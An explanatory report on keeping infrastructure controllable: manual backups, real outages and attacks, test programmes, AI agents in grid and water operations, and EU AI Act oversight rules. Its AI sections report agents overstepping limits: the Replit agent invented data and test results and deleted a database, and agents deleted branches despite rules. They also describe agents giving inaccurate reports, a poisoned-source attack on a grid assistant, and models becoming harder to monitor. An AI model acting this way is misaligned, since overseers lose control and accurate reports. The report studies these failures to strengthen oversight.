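All three routes can fail together if they depend on the same thing. In a power cut, the radio link to the tank may fail, so the command from the control room never arrives. A technician who drives out may find that the button does nothing because the motor has no power, and that the hand valve is behind a gate whose electric lock won't open. A mechanical key for the gate would make the hand valve usable again for a few euros. An engineer can find such problems by listing what each route needs and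 looking for anything that appears more than once.

Some dependencies are easy to miss. The panel beside the valve may send its commands through the same controller as the control room, so a fault there would disable both. The technician may need the company's phone system to learn which valve to turn, or a login to open the drawings. A second network link adds little protection if its cable lies in the same trench as the first.

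### Why shutdown systems are separate

A safety shutdown system detects a dangerous condition and brings the process to a safe state by itself. Engineers usually give it its own sensors, controller and valves, separate from ordinary control, because a failure of ordinary control is one of the dangers it has to protect against.

Suppose the tank's controller fails dangerously once in ten years, and the shutdown system fails one time in 100 when needed. If the two failures are unrelated, they coincide about once in 1,000 years. But if one controller failure in ten also disables the shutdown system, perhaps because both use the same gauge, the tank has no protection about once in 100 years. In that case, giving the shutdown system its own gauge would reduce the risk much more than fitting a better shutdown valve.

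Keeping the shutdown system separate from the ordinary control system also makes it easier to test. Engineers often adjust the ordinary control system and connect it to other networks, and each change can introduce a fault. The shutdown system has only a few simple tasks, so engineers can test all of them and then leave it unchanged. Operators still need to know whether it has acted, and a one-way link can send them that information without letting commands in.

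Extra equipment can also shut the process down when nothing is wrong. And a separate device can itself fail, as the overfill switch at Buncefield did.

### Farms that nobody could command

On 29 December 2025, an attacker damaged equipment at energy sites in Poland. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026), by one of the country's national cybersecurity teams, found that at least 30 wind and solar farms lost contact with the companies that run the local grids. Each farm connects to the grid through a substation, usually unstaffed, where a remote terminal unit sends readings to the grid company and carries out its commands. The attacker disabled these units, so the grid companies could not monitor the farms or control them remotely, but the farms continued to generate electricity.

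The attack therefore caused a loss of view and control, but not of service. An operator loses view when usable information stops arriving, and loses control when commands no longer work. A loss of service means customers no longer get what the system supplies. Each can happen alone. FirstEnergy's operators lost much of their view in 2003, when their alarms stopped, but could still have disconnected customers. An operator who watches a tank fill while the inlet valve is jammed has lost control but not view.

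When service continues, the operator usually has time to send somebody to the site. But the situation can get worse without anyone noticing, and the operator may be unable to respond if it does. According to CERT Polska, the attacker's access created a risk of disruption to the farms' output. The Polish grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped, but that might not be true of a larger group of farms or a grid with less in reserve. A grid company with a breaker at its own end of the line can still disconnect a farm it cannot control, but this also cuts off the farm's supply to the grid.

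Substations of this kind have a main and a backup link to the grid company, but both end at the same unit and are useless when it is broken. At some farms, the attacker also damaged the computer that shows on-site staff the substation's condition. In two cases, the attacker disabled relays that detect electrical faults and disconnect the faulty equipment. Anyone who then visited the substation would have had less information and perhaps less protection than usual.

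On 23 December 2015, attackers used the control systems of three Ukrainian electricity distribution companies to open breakers, cutting power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the breakers by hand, which restored supply within about six hours. The companies' remote control took much longer to repair.

This worked because the breakers could still be closed by hand and the crews knew how to do it. Working by hand also requires enough crews. If a company has five, and each can reach and repair two substations a day, 30 damaged substations will take three days. A remote command can reach all 30 within seconds, so a company that plans to use site visits instead needs to decide which sites the crews should visit first.

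### A backup network as the way in

The same morning, the attacker stopped part of a plant that supplies heat to about 50,000 people. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* says plant staff found several controllers stopped and locked with a password. A steam turbine and the plant's water treatment shut down. The staff reset the controllers to factory settings and loaded saved copies of the control programs quickly enough that customers lost neither heat nor electricity.

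The saved programs made this recovery possible, but resetting the controllers erased their logs, which the manufacturer could not recover. The staff did not know they were under attack. They assumed that one of the contractors doing maintenance at the time had made a mistake. Recovery began at about 7:30, but the attacker remained in the network until about 10:10 and could have interfered with the repairs. In a similar case, it would be safer to disconnect outside links and, if the process can wait, copy the logs before restoring anything.

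The attacker had reached the plant from a wind farm, through a private mobile network that a grid company used to communicate with both. Substations often use such networks as a backup link, and sometimes as the main one, but a backup link that lets operators reach the equipment can also let an intruder reach it. This network allowed any connected device to contact any other, which surveys found to be common in Poland. CERT Polska recommends that plants trust these networks no more than the internet, allow only necessary connections, and include the networks in security tests.

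### Locked out by the fault

On 4 October 2021, a mistake at Facebook (now Meta) stopped the company's services and cut off the engineers who had to restore them. According to Facebook (2021), engineers were doing routine maintenance on the backbone, the network that connects its data centres, when a command meant to assess capacity disconnected the entire backbone. A program that checks such commands failed to stop it because of a bug.

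An automatic safeguard then made the outage worse. The company's DNS servers translate web names into the numerical addresses that computers use. When one of these servers cannot reach the data centres, it stops advertising its address to the internet, because its connection is probably faulty. This is sensible when one location has a fault, but with the backbone down, every location stopped advertising at once, so nobody outside could find the servers even though they were still running.

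Facebook's engineers could not reach its data centres over the normal network or the separate one kept for emergencies. The loss of DNS also broke many of their tools for investigating the failure. Facebook therefore sent people to the data centres, where security slowed them down because the buildings are hard to enter and the equipment is hard to alter even with physical access. Facebook does not explain why the emergency network failed at the same time, which another company would most need to know to avoid the same problem.

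Restarting was easier because engineers had practised it in what the company calls "storm" drills, which take a service, a data centre or a whole region offline. Power use at individual data centres had dropped by tens of megawatts, and a sudden rise could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. The engineers used their experience from the drills to increase the load gradually, and no further large failures followed. But no drill had simulated the loss of the whole backbone, so they had never practised working without their usual access.

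### Automation that could not repair itself

Engineers at the cloud provider Amazon Web Services (AWS) had to manually repair a fault that their automation had caused. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes the failure, which began in Northern Virginia at 23:48 Pacific time on 19 October 2025. DynamoDB is a database that many other AWS services rely on. Three copies of a program independently update the DNS record that tells other computers where to find DynamoDB, so that one copy can fail without harm.

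That night, one copy fell far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan for the record was newer than the one in use, but this was no longer true by the time it applied the plan, so it replaced a newer plan with an older one. Another copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted the older plan while it was in use. This left the record empty, and none of the three copies could apply a new plan. Running three copies protected AWS against the failure of one, but also allowed two working copies to interfere with each other.

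Engineers had traced the problem to DNS by 00:38. By 01:15 they had repaired the internal tools they needed for the rest of the work, and by 02:25 they had restored the record. The repair took 2 hours and 37 minutes, but the disruption lasted more than 14 hours, until 14:20.

Much of the delay came from a system that tracks AWS's physical servers. It had lost contact with many of them while the database was down. When the database returned, the system tried to register so many servers at once that registrations expired before it could complete them, and it had to start them again. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers tried several remedies before they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines at 04:14. By 05:28, every server was registered again.

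New machines were going into service before their network settings arrived, so they failed health checks even though nothing was wrong with them. The automation removed capacity in response. At 09:36 that morning, engineers also disabled this automatic removal, which brought the healthy capacity back into use. They could do this because AWS had a way to switch off one function while the rest continued to run.

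A fallback that starts only when data is missing does not protect against false data. AWS's customer support site was designed to bypass an account-data system if requests to that system failed. The site moved to another region as planned, but the account-data system then returned invalid data. This did not trigger the bypass, and the site shut out legitimate users until 02:40.

After the outage, AWS disabled the DNS automation worldwide until it could correct the fault. It also began building tests of how the server-tracking system recovers.

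### Restarting the Iberian grid

Most power stations need electricity for their own pumps and controls before they can produce any. After a blackout, operators must bring in power from a neighbouring grid or begin with stations that can start without outside power, which is called a black start. They connect some customers to each station, balance generation with demand, and gradually join these separate "islands".

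After the grid collapse in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, operators restored supply through local restarts and power from neighbouring zones. Power Peak Digest reports that eight electrical islands were running in Spain by 15:30, about three hours after the collapse. But local restarts failed in several areas, including Galicia, Cantabria, Toledo and Andalusia, according to Power Magazine, and operators had to bring in power from neighbouring zones. The next morning, Portugal's transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and Spain's at about 4:00. Red Eléctrica (2025) says that 99.95 per cent of Spanish demand was restored by 7:00.

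Some black-start stations were difficult to start, and some islands were hard to keep stable because operators could not control the solar and wind power in them. Suppose a hydroelectric station supplies an island that uses 50 megawatts, and the station cannot run steadily below 30. If 25 megawatts of rooftop solar reconnect automatically, the station has to drop to 25, and the island may collapse. The European expert panel recommended clear rules for when rooftop solar may reconnect.

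Voice communication also failed at local network companies and power stations. The national grid operators' own systems kept working, but were of little use for calling people whose lines were down. Restoring power requires these calls because a station that adds power before anyone has connected customers to use it can upset the balance between supply and demand.

Spain's competition regulator, the CNMC, later inspected nine hydroelectric stations and one distribution company. González's *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (2026) reports that the regulator judged the restoration "swift and effective" but found that nobody had fully tested the process beforehand. Some stations in the restoration plans were unavailable when operators needed them, so others had to replace them. The regulator wants Red Eléctrica to monitor these stations more closely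 and to prevent their planned outages from coinciding. The inquiry also found outdated plans, according to Qué!'s *La investigación del apagón de la CNMC* (2026). RTVE's *Bruselas abre expediente a España por no actualizar su plan de respuesta* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened proceedings against Spain in October 2026 for not updating its national blackout response plan, which was due that January.

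The expert panel recommended realistic black-start tests every three years, and joint training at least as often for grid operators, local network companies and major grid users. Digital Substation adds that a test is also due after significant changes to voltage regulators or protection systems. The panel also wanted grid operators and key power stations to have at least 24 hours of voice communication and readings that do not depend on public networks. Spain took about 18.5 hours to restore nearly all its demand, about 5.5 hours less than that minimum. Portugal's grid operator, REN, said most of the panel's measures were already in place there or under way, according to Lusa's *Iberia power blackout probe recommendations being implemented* (2026).

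### A programme of tests

A useful test removes whatever the real failure would remove. If a technician practises closing the tank's inlet with the lights on and the gate open, the test will not reveal that the gate's lock needs electricity. The table gives a possible programme. The three-year interval and the 24-hour figure follow the panel's recommendations, and the other figures are starting points that each plant should adjust.

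| Control to exercise | Simulated loss | How often | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the tank's inlet by hand | Network, mains power and electric gate lock | Every six months, with a different crew each time | Inflow stops within 85 minutes of the decision, and a dip confirms it |
| Automatic shutdown of the inflow | The tank's ordinary controller | Every year | The valve closes fully, and somebody confirms afterwards that the system is back in service |
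| Reloading a controller's program | The controller's memory and its network connection | Every year, on a spare controller | The correct program is running within two hours |
| Engineers' access to a data centre | Main network, DNS and login service | Every year | An engineer reaches the equipment and reverses a harmless change within an hour |
| Calls and readings between key sites | Mains power and public networks | Every year | Every site can call and send readings for 24 hours |
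| Black start of a power station | All supply from the grid | Every three years and after significant changes | The station starts, energises a line and stays stable as operators add demand |

The pass mark should be based on the time before the tank overflows, which is 150 minutes with the outlet shut. Suppose software takes 25 minutes to detect that the level and the flows don't match, and the crew then takes 40 minutes to judge what is wrong and choose a response. That leaves 85 minutes. The technician needs 75 to drive out and close the valve, and the flow takes another 5 to stop, so the crew has 5 minutes to spare. If the technician spends 15 minutes looking for someone with a key to the gate, the inflow stops 10 minutes too late and 20 cubic metres spill.

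A few successful tests are weak evidence that a station will reliably start without the grid. If a station has a 26 per cent chance of failing each time it tries, its chance of passing ten tests in a row is 0.74¹⁰, or about 5 per cent. Ten passes therefore rule out a failure rate above 26 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, but they don't rule out a rate of 20 per cent. At one test every three years, ten tests take about three decades. A grid operator can learn faster by combining results from similar stations. If 30 stations each pass once, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 10 per cent, provided that the stations are similar. Recording why each test failed is also useful, because a flat starter battery at one station may mean that others need checking.

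Some failures are too dangerous to create on purpose, such as blacking out a whole country to practise restarting its grid. Engineers can test the stages of a restart separately, but the tests should overlap. If one test ends with the power station running and the next begins with a power line already live, neither shows whether the station can energise the line.

### What manual backups cost

Manual backups cost money even when nobody uses them. Suppose a technician on call costs a water company €60,000 a year, and a flood costs €990,000. If the remote controls fail during an overflow once in 50 years, the technician saves at most 990,000 / 50 = €19,800 a year and is not worth the cost for one tank. Sharing the technician among ten such tanks raises the possible saving to €198,000 a year, but this assumes the tanks have these emergencies on different days. If one network failure affects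 all ten, the technician can probably prevent only one or two of the floods in 2.5 hours.

Working by hand also brings dangers. Technicians have to travel in bad weather and work near live equipment or a tank that may be about to overflow. They may leave a valve on manual control afterwards, so the automation cannot move it next time. Manual controls may give no protection against events that unfold in seconds, as Spain's grid operators found with their shunt reactors.

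Easier access for technicians can mean easier access for intruders. Facebook considered its strict security worthwhile even though it slowed recovery from an outage, because the security helps every day and such outages should be rare. That is reasonable for a social network, but at a water works a ten-minute delay can cause a flood. The company there might instead keep a key in a sealed box on site, with an alarm that sounds when someone opens it.

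Sometimes a simple automatic device is a better backup than a person. A float that shuts the inlet mechanically when the tank is nearly full needs no power, network, login or technician, and floats on all ten tanks could act at the same time. But a float can stick, so somebody has to lift each one regularly and check that the flow stops.

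## What changes when an AI agent runs the system and reports on it?

A float only shuts the tank's inlet, whereas an AI agent can choose between many actions, carry one out, judge whether it worked and write the report that the operator reads. If the agent wrongly concludes that the inlet has closed, its report will be wrong too.

### Where operators use AI

In late 2026, AI mostly advises the people who run physical infrastructure. *Market Insight*, a study of grid operations by the consultancy Verdantix, finds growing use of AI in forecasting, planning and equipment monitoring, but only limited use in real-time autonomous control because of security, regulatory and operational risks. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who doubts that most utilities could determine afterwards what an AI system had read and done, or why.

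The California Independent System Operator (CAISO), which coordinates grid reliability across much of the western United States, already uses AI agents in its daily work. Owners of power stations and lines send it about 700 new requests a day to take equipment out of service for maintenance, and reviewing them takes about 40 hours of staff time. Khuhro, in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations*, reports that each night the agents check more than 500 requests for the next day in under eight minutes and flag anomalies for the reviewers. Other agents answer questions about procedures and watch critical outages, but people still make the decisions. Khuhro is an executive at OATI, the company that built the system with CAISO.

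AI has a narrower role in direct control. According to CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from agencies in seven countries, some industrial controllers run small, pre-trained models that detect local anomalies, balance loads or help maintain a safe state. Large language models, which many AI agents use, typically work on a company's business networks, sometimes with data copied from the plant. The guidance states that these language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial environments.

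Developers are working on agents that would do more. *Turn it off and on again, but for critical infrastructure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a research agent that reads six counts of network traffic and decides whether to reboot a live industrial process. Such an agent could not determine from traffic counts alone whether a tank was nearly full. Rockwell Automation and NVIDIA have demonstrated an agent that writes code for industrial controllers. It is expected to go on sale in early 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Rockwell and NVIDIA Demonstrate Offline AI Agent for Local PLC Code*. *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) reports that the US Department of Energy is also funding AI tools to support grid operators in real time.

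Coding agents already delete files, run commands and publish code on a person's behalf. Some have access to live systems, as the Replit agent did when it deleted a database in July 2025.

### One model acts, interprets and reports

In an ordinary control room, a controller moves the valve, a meter measures the flow and a separate program keeps the log. An operator can sometimes discover a fault in one of these from the other two. An agent's report combines all three in a sentence such as "The inlet is closed". That sentence may be based on a flow reading, the valve's position, or only a reply that the controller accepted the command. The valve light at Three Mile Island also showed only the command, but it always depended on that same signal, while the basis of an agent's statement can change from one report to the next.

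An agent can also be wrong when it has seen the correct information. In one session that Yan and colleagues examined, a coding agent tried to open a file in the wrong location after its search had found the correct location. It later reported that a step was missing from the software's setup, although it had inspected a file containing that step. The Replit agent invented data and test results before it deleted the database. An operator therefore cannot treat an agent's report as an independent measurement, even if the agent had access to good instruments.

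Some models write out their reasoning before they act, and a supervisor can check it for mistakes. But the same model produces both the reasoning and the action, and the reasoning is becoming less dependable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A sensible explanation is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the state of the tank.

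False information can also reach the agent from outside. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical grid assistant that reads manuals, maintenance records and suppliers' notices. An attacker changes one of these sources, and the assistant recommends a plausible but unsafe switching action. An operator who checks the document the assistant cites will find that it does recommend the action. To discover the problem, the operator needs a copy of the document from another source or a calculation of what the switching would do.

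### Instructions and enforced limits

An operator might tell an agent never to fill the tank above 900 cubic metres. That instruction is only part of the agent's input, and the agent may misinterpret it or fail to follow it. A separate controller that rejects any command to open the inlet once the tank reaches 900 cubic metres enforces the limit regardless of the agent's reasoning. Thapa and colleagues recommend "bounded deployment", in which the agent has few permissions, is isolated from other systems, needs approval for some actions and makes changes that can be reversed.

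Even an enforced limit can fail if the agent can open the inlet by a route the limit doesn't cover, or if the gauge is wrong. If the gauge sticks at 700, the controller will keep accepting commands while the tank overflows.

In *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), independent researcher Ting Yan (not Haoze Yan, who led the work on clustered errors) investigated how limits on coding agents fail in practice. Yan collected 1,161 public problem reports about three coding agents (Claude Code, OpenAI Codex and Gemini CLI), ranked them with a script, and made decisions on 106. From these, Yan reconstructed 30 incidents in which an agent's action, or a change in the controls on it, differed from what the user expected.

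One Gemini CLI user wrote rules to stop the agent from running dangerous commands, including any that delete a branch, which is a separate line of work in a software project. The program listed 14 such rules as active, but the agent still deleted a branch twice. Another contributor reproduced the fault and found that the program had loaded the rules but did not enforce them for commands of this type. The user recovered the branch from a copy stored elsewhere.

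Such clear failures were rare among the 30 incidents. The table lists Yan's four categories, each with an invented equivalent at the water works.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Example from a coding agent | Equivalent at the water works |
|---|---|---|---|
| An enforced control failed, though the user understood it correctly | 3 | Active rules did not prevent the deletion of a branch | The controller lists the 900 limit but never applies it |
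| The user could not see what a control covered or what enforced it | 17 | Safety rules loaded only when the agent used one particular tool | The limit applies to commands from the screen but not from the agent |
| The user treated a written instruction as an enforced rule | 5 | The agent deleted thousands of current notes after the user asked to see a list first | The agent misreads "ask before filling" |
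| The user did not know that the agent or its software could do something | 5 | The user's email address appeared in saved changes to the code | The agent can change alarm settings |

In the second row's example, a Claude Code user had put safety rules in a project folder, as the product's documentation allowed. The agent edited files there using a method that did not load the rules, and it inserted an invisible character that corrupted a document. The user noticed days later, by which time the backups contained the same damage. The user needed to know which of the agent's actions the rules covered. Making the software that loaded the rules more reliable would not have helped, because it had worked as designed.

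Hidden controls can also block an action the user wants. In Codex Desktop, some users gave the agent full access and told it never to ask for approval, but a setting they could not see still blocked deletions they had authorised. With approval requests off, they could not approve the deletions. A similar conflict at the water works could stop an agent from closing the inlet during an overflow, so the operator should be able to close it without the agent.

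### Noticing too late

None of the 30 reports described anyone noticing a problem before the agent's action began. In 9 incidents, the user noticed during the action. In 5, they noticed afterwards but before it had further effects, and in 16 only after it had caused damage. A stop button could not have prevented the damage in those 16 cases unless the user had some earlier warning.

Even when users noticed a problem, stopping the agent did not always help. Their interventions fully contained the problem in 6 incidents, partly contained it in 8, and failed in 8. Users did not try to intervene in 5 others, and the result is unknown in 3. One user typed "STOP" when Gemini CLI began making edits that nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing but then ran a command to undo its changes, without checking whether this would also destroy the user's unsaved work.

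Some users could not tell what the agent had already done. In one incident, part of the software reported an error after another part had completed the change. The error prompted a second attempt, which duplicated the work. At the water works, an agent that sent the command "raise the inflow by 20" twice would increase the inflow from 120 to 160 cubic metres an hour instead of 140. The command "set the inflow to 140" is safer to repeat because it has the same effect however many times the agent sends it.

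Another user's computer shut down unexpectedly while Codex was working. The user resumed the session and finished the job, but after two more restarts the recent conversation had disappeared and an old checkpoint had returned, with a "Continue" button. The user did not press it because the agent might have repeated steps that had already had real effects.

Yan proposes three design requirements based on these incidents:

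1. Show where a permission applies. When users hand over a task, they should see which actions a limit covers, how long it lasts, which part of the software enforces it and what can bypass it.
2. Make the result of stopping visible. The software should distinguish completed actions from cancelled ones and prevent a second attempt from duplicating a change.
3. State what a recovery restores. Before users press "Continue", they should see which steps the agent will repeat. They should also know whether they are restoring only the conversation or the files and outside systems too.

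Yan presents these as requirements to test, and the incidents are not evidence of how well they would work. Yan chose well-documented incidents, so the study also can't be used to estimate how often agents fail or to judge which product is safest. One researcher coded all 30 incidents and did not carry out a planned consistency check. An AI assistant suggested categories, though Yan made the final decisions. New kinds of technical fault were still appearing when Yan stopped reading, so the sample probably misses others. For many incidents, the only evidence of the cause is the user's account.

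Most of the users were experienced developers with access to detailed logs and often to the agent's source code. Yan suggests that people with less information would find such failures harder to handle, but the study did not test this. A water company would also be less able to undo the damage, because it cannot restore a flooded site from a saved copy.

### Checking an agent's work

An agent's report needs an independent check, just as a doubtful gauge does. If the agent reports that the inlet is closed, the operator should look at the flow meter. If it reports that it has repaired a database, an engineer should query the database directly. CISA recommends training staff to test AI output against other sources, such as vibration, temperature and voltage readings, or what they see and hear themselves.

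The program that carries out the agent's commands should write the log and store it where the agent cannot change it, because a log written by the agent is only another of its reports. A useful entry gives the command, the time, the system's reply and the result of any permission check. In the branch-deletion case, such an entry could have shown that the program never checked the rules, whereas the list of active rules made everything seem in order.

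Before the agent changes any settings or data, a separate program should save a copy that the agent cannot delete. One copy may not be enough. If the company makes a copy every day and keeps only the last three, all of them will contain an error that is discovered five days after it occurs. Keeping an occasional copy for several months would protect against this at little extra cost.

To stop an agent, an engineer should first remove its permission to send commands, then check for scheduled tasks, pending commands and partly completed changes. One Codex user had limited a task to 17 runs but counted 116 in the logs. A display of the run count would have exposed the problem at the eighteenth run.

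A half-finished change can be more dangerous than either the old arrangement or the new one. Suppose an agent is switching customers from one water tank to another. If the operator stops the agent after it closes the first tank's outlet but before it opens the second's, the customers have no water. The operator therefore needs a list of completed steps from the log, and readings that confirm them, before deciding whether to reverse the change or finish it by hand.

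If an agent makes 200 changes a day and a person needs three minutes to check each one, checking them all takes ten hours. A company can reduce this time by automatically comparing routine changes with meter readings and reserving human checks for actions that are hard to reverse or could cause serious harm.

### When should a supervisor take back control?

Yan and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a supervisor might divide work between a person and an agent. It uses their finding that an agent's recent errors help to predict later ones. In a simplified version with one type of error, the expected rate of errors at time t is

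λ(t) = μ + (1 − e) × Σ a × 2^(−(t − tᵢ)/h)

Here μ is the rate when there have been no recent errors. Each past error, at time tᵢ, adds an amount a to the rate, and this addition halves every h hours. The effort spent on checking, e, ranges from 0 (none) to 1 (the maximum).

Suppose μ is 0.1 errors an hour, a is 0.5 and h is one hour. If an agent makes two errors an hour apart and nobody is checking, the error rate just after the second is 0.1 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.85 an hour. After three hours without another error, it falls to about 0.19. The supervisor has a good reason to take over after the second error and a weaker reason to keep control three hours later.

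Checking with an effort of 0.6 reduces the rate after the second error from 0.85 to 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.4. It also reduces the average number of further errors that each error leads to from about 0.72 to about 0.29. This shortens the average chain from 1 / (1 − 0.72), or about 3.6 errors, to 1.4.

The full model includes two types of error: mistaken beliefs about the project and actions that the agent cannot take or is not allowed to take. It weighs the value of the work against the expense of running the agent and of employing and using the human supervisor, and against the drawbacks of handovers and sudden changes in quality. Yan and colleagues trained a program in a simulation to decide how much to check and how urgently to switch control. The program achieved a better overall score in the model than leaving either the agent or the supervisor in charge throughout.

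The program's score depended on whether it remembered when errors had occurred. If it knew only the total number of errors, it scored worse than a person in charge throughout when both started under human control.

The best division of work also depended heavily on the assumptions. When the agent began in control, the person was in charge for 0.9 per cent of the time if past errors had half their standard effect, 46.4 per cent if they had the standard effect and 73.6 per cent if they had one and a half times that effect. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 0.75 to 1.25 times its standard value cut the person's share from 76.0 to 13.7 per cent, and errors increased. A company that underestimates the damage from an error, or overestimates the cost of supervision, could therefore use the model to justify too little oversight.

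The model also assumes the supervisor learns of errors promptly. Ting Yan's incidents suggest this is often unrealistic, since more than half of the users involved noticed only after the damage. In the example above, a supervisor who had missed both errors would calculate a rate of 0.1 when the true rate was 0.85, and might leave the agent alone when it most needed attention. Haoze Yan and colleagues acknowledge that slow detection could make continuous supervision more valuable, but they did not model slow detection.

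The model makes other assumptions that favour taking over. It treats human-directed work as more reliable and assumes that checking reduces later errors. Human feedback improved code repair in some experiments, but the benefit depended on the quality of the feedback. The model also includes a penalty for each handover but assumes that the person is no slower at first, although the takeover experiments suggest that someone who has been watching automation may well be slower.

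The model is also not a design for an emergency stop. The supervisor chooses how likely a switch is at each moment, but not exactly when it happens. At a rate of six switches an hour, the average wait is ten minutes, and there is a 61 per cent chance of no switch in the first five. Yan and colleagues say that a critical incident may require an immediate override, which the model leaves out. The tank would need a separate control that closes the inlet at once.

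### How AI can widen the operator's view

AI can also help operators notice things they would otherwise miss. A person cannot continuously watch the roughly 3,000 outages active at any time in CAISO's region, but an agent can compare them with changing conditions and raise an alert. CAISO's system also provides a map of each area's spare capacity, which Khuhro says did not exist before. Looking up a procedure now takes seconds instead of minutes, which leaves the operator more time to act.

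Managing alarm floods is another promising use of AI. *Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) presents an AI alarm tool from the US National Laboratory of the Rockies that runs on a company's own computers, so confidential grid data can stay on site. EPRI (2026) has also developed an AI application for managing alarms. In the experiment by Amazu and colleagues, ranking the alarms helped, but adding AI advice did not clearly help. This supports using AI to sort alarms more than using it to tell operators what to do.

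Comparing the tank's level with its flows requires only arithmetic, but much useful evidence is in text. A language model that read the operators' notes and maintenance requests at Buncefield might have connected the recorded gauge failures, though it could not have counted the ones nobody wrote down. Stanford Bits & Watts reports that utilities' records are often spread across old systems and suppliers' platforms, which limits what AI can find.

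CAISO tried to make its system trustworthy before relying on it. Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan, in *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*, write that the system cites past requests and operating procedures to support its answers, so reviewers can look up the originals. During the pilot, staff tested four agents separately because AI can produce false statements, according to Latitude Media's *Under the hood of CAISO's AI outage management pilot*. The published results cover speed and new displays, but not how many errors the agents miss or whether reviewers catch more errors than before.

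AI may also perform worst when operators most need it. Choi's obstacles to using AI on the grid include a shortage of training data and extreme conditions that were absent from a model's training. CISA warns that false alarms can distract operators, and that people who rely on AI may miss what it misses and lose the skills to work without it.

At the panel that Khuhro describes, someone asked how to test for critical events that a model fails to report. The speakers recommended comparing the model with older methods and keeping people as a second line of defence. That defence works only if people check some of the cases the AI has passed. Suppose 5 of each day's 500 maintenance requests contain a serious mistake and the AI flags 4 of them. Reviewers who read only the flagged requests will never see the fifth, and may conclude that the AI misses nothing. If they also check a random tenth of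 the unflagged requests, they have a one in ten chance of finding the missed mistake on any day, and about a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one within 30 days.

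## What do laws and standards require?

Companies can choose to check some of the cases their AI has passed, but from 2 December 2027 the European Union's AI Act of 2024 will require them to supervise some of the AI in their infrastructure. Article 14 of the Act sets out what human overseers must be able to do. An international specification and industry rules fill in some of the details Article 14 leaves open.

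### Article 14 clause by clause

The AI Act divides duties between providers, which develop an AI system and put it on the market, and deployers, which use it. Under Article 14, providers of "high-risk" systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The European Commission's *Article 14* page, which gives the text as it stood on 27 July 2026, lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". Suppose the water works buys an AI system that reads the tank's gauge and flow meters and closes the inlet when it predicts an overflow.

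Under clause (a), overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do and monitor it for anomalies. The supplier would probably have to explain that the predictions depend on the outflow meter and give operators a way to notice when the meter freezes.

Under clause (b), overseers must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is the weakest of the five clauses, because a warning in the manual might satisfy it. Operators might learn more from practising with a system that fails.

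Under clause (c), overseers must be able to interpret the output correctly. If the system shows the inlet as closed, the operator needs to know whether it measured the flow or only sent a command. The valve light at Three Mile Island would not have met this requirement, because it showed only that the valve had been commanded to close.

Clause (d) gives overseers the power to ignore, override or reverse the output, or not to use the system at all. The operator must therefore be able to close the inlet without the AI opening it again. This power can conflict with safety. Under British nuclear guidance, for example, operators should not be able to stop a safety system that is responding correctly. The words "as appropriate and proportionate" may allow a provider to make some overrides difficult.

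Clause (e) requires a stop button or similar procedure that brings the system to a halt "in a safe state". Stopping the AI does not necessarily make the process it controls safe. If an operator stops an AI system that switches reactors on a grid, the grid keeps running, and something else has to control the voltage. At the water works, the provider would have to decide whether the inlet stays open or closes when an operator stops the AI.

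Article 14 sets no time limit or success rate for human oversight. Its only fixed procedure is for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

### Which infrastructure systems are high-risk?

Article 14 covers AI systems intended as safety components in critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, redefined a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Systems used only for convenience or efficiency do not count, unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

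McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a law firm's briefing, says that under the Commission's draft guidelines the deployer must also be a designated "critical entity". A small water works might therefore fall outside the Act even if its AI could flood a street.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives draft examples, including these:

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
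|---|---|---|
| Pressure sensor for drinking water | Yes | It is a safety component in the water supply |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes | It supports critical functions |
| Detecting anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | It only adds to the operator's information |
| Warning a grid control centre of a likely outage | No | It is one precaution among several, and a false warning causes no outage |
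| Forecasting gaps between electricity supply and demand | No | It has no direct link to harm |

The reasoning about outage warnings covers false alarms but not missed ones. FirstEnergy's alarm software did not cause an outage by itself in 2003, but operators took its silence to mean that nothing was wrong. Control centre operators who come to depend on an AI warning could make the same mistake.

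The two examples of anomaly detection are also hard to tell apart. The second system is not treated as high-risk partly because an operator checks its output. But Article 14 then does not apply, so the provider has no duty under it to make that check possible. A company could avoid the oversight duties by pointing to a human reviewer whose ability to check the output nobody has tested.

The Act is also unclear about AI that runs the process itself. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 55* reproduces the Act's explanation of safety components, which describes them as protective systems that the infrastructure does not need in order to function. An AI system that detects overflows fits this description better than one that controls the tank's inflow all day, although the second could do more damage. The 2026 amendment probably counts the second as a safety component if its failure would endanger people.

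The Commission's guidelines may still change. According to Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026), they are not binding, but regulators will probably use them as a benchmark, and the final version should appear before the duties apply. The Act generally does not treat conventional controllers that only follow engineers' rules as AI systems, so it would not have covered the tank's original controller with its frozen meter.

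### What the supplier and the water company owe

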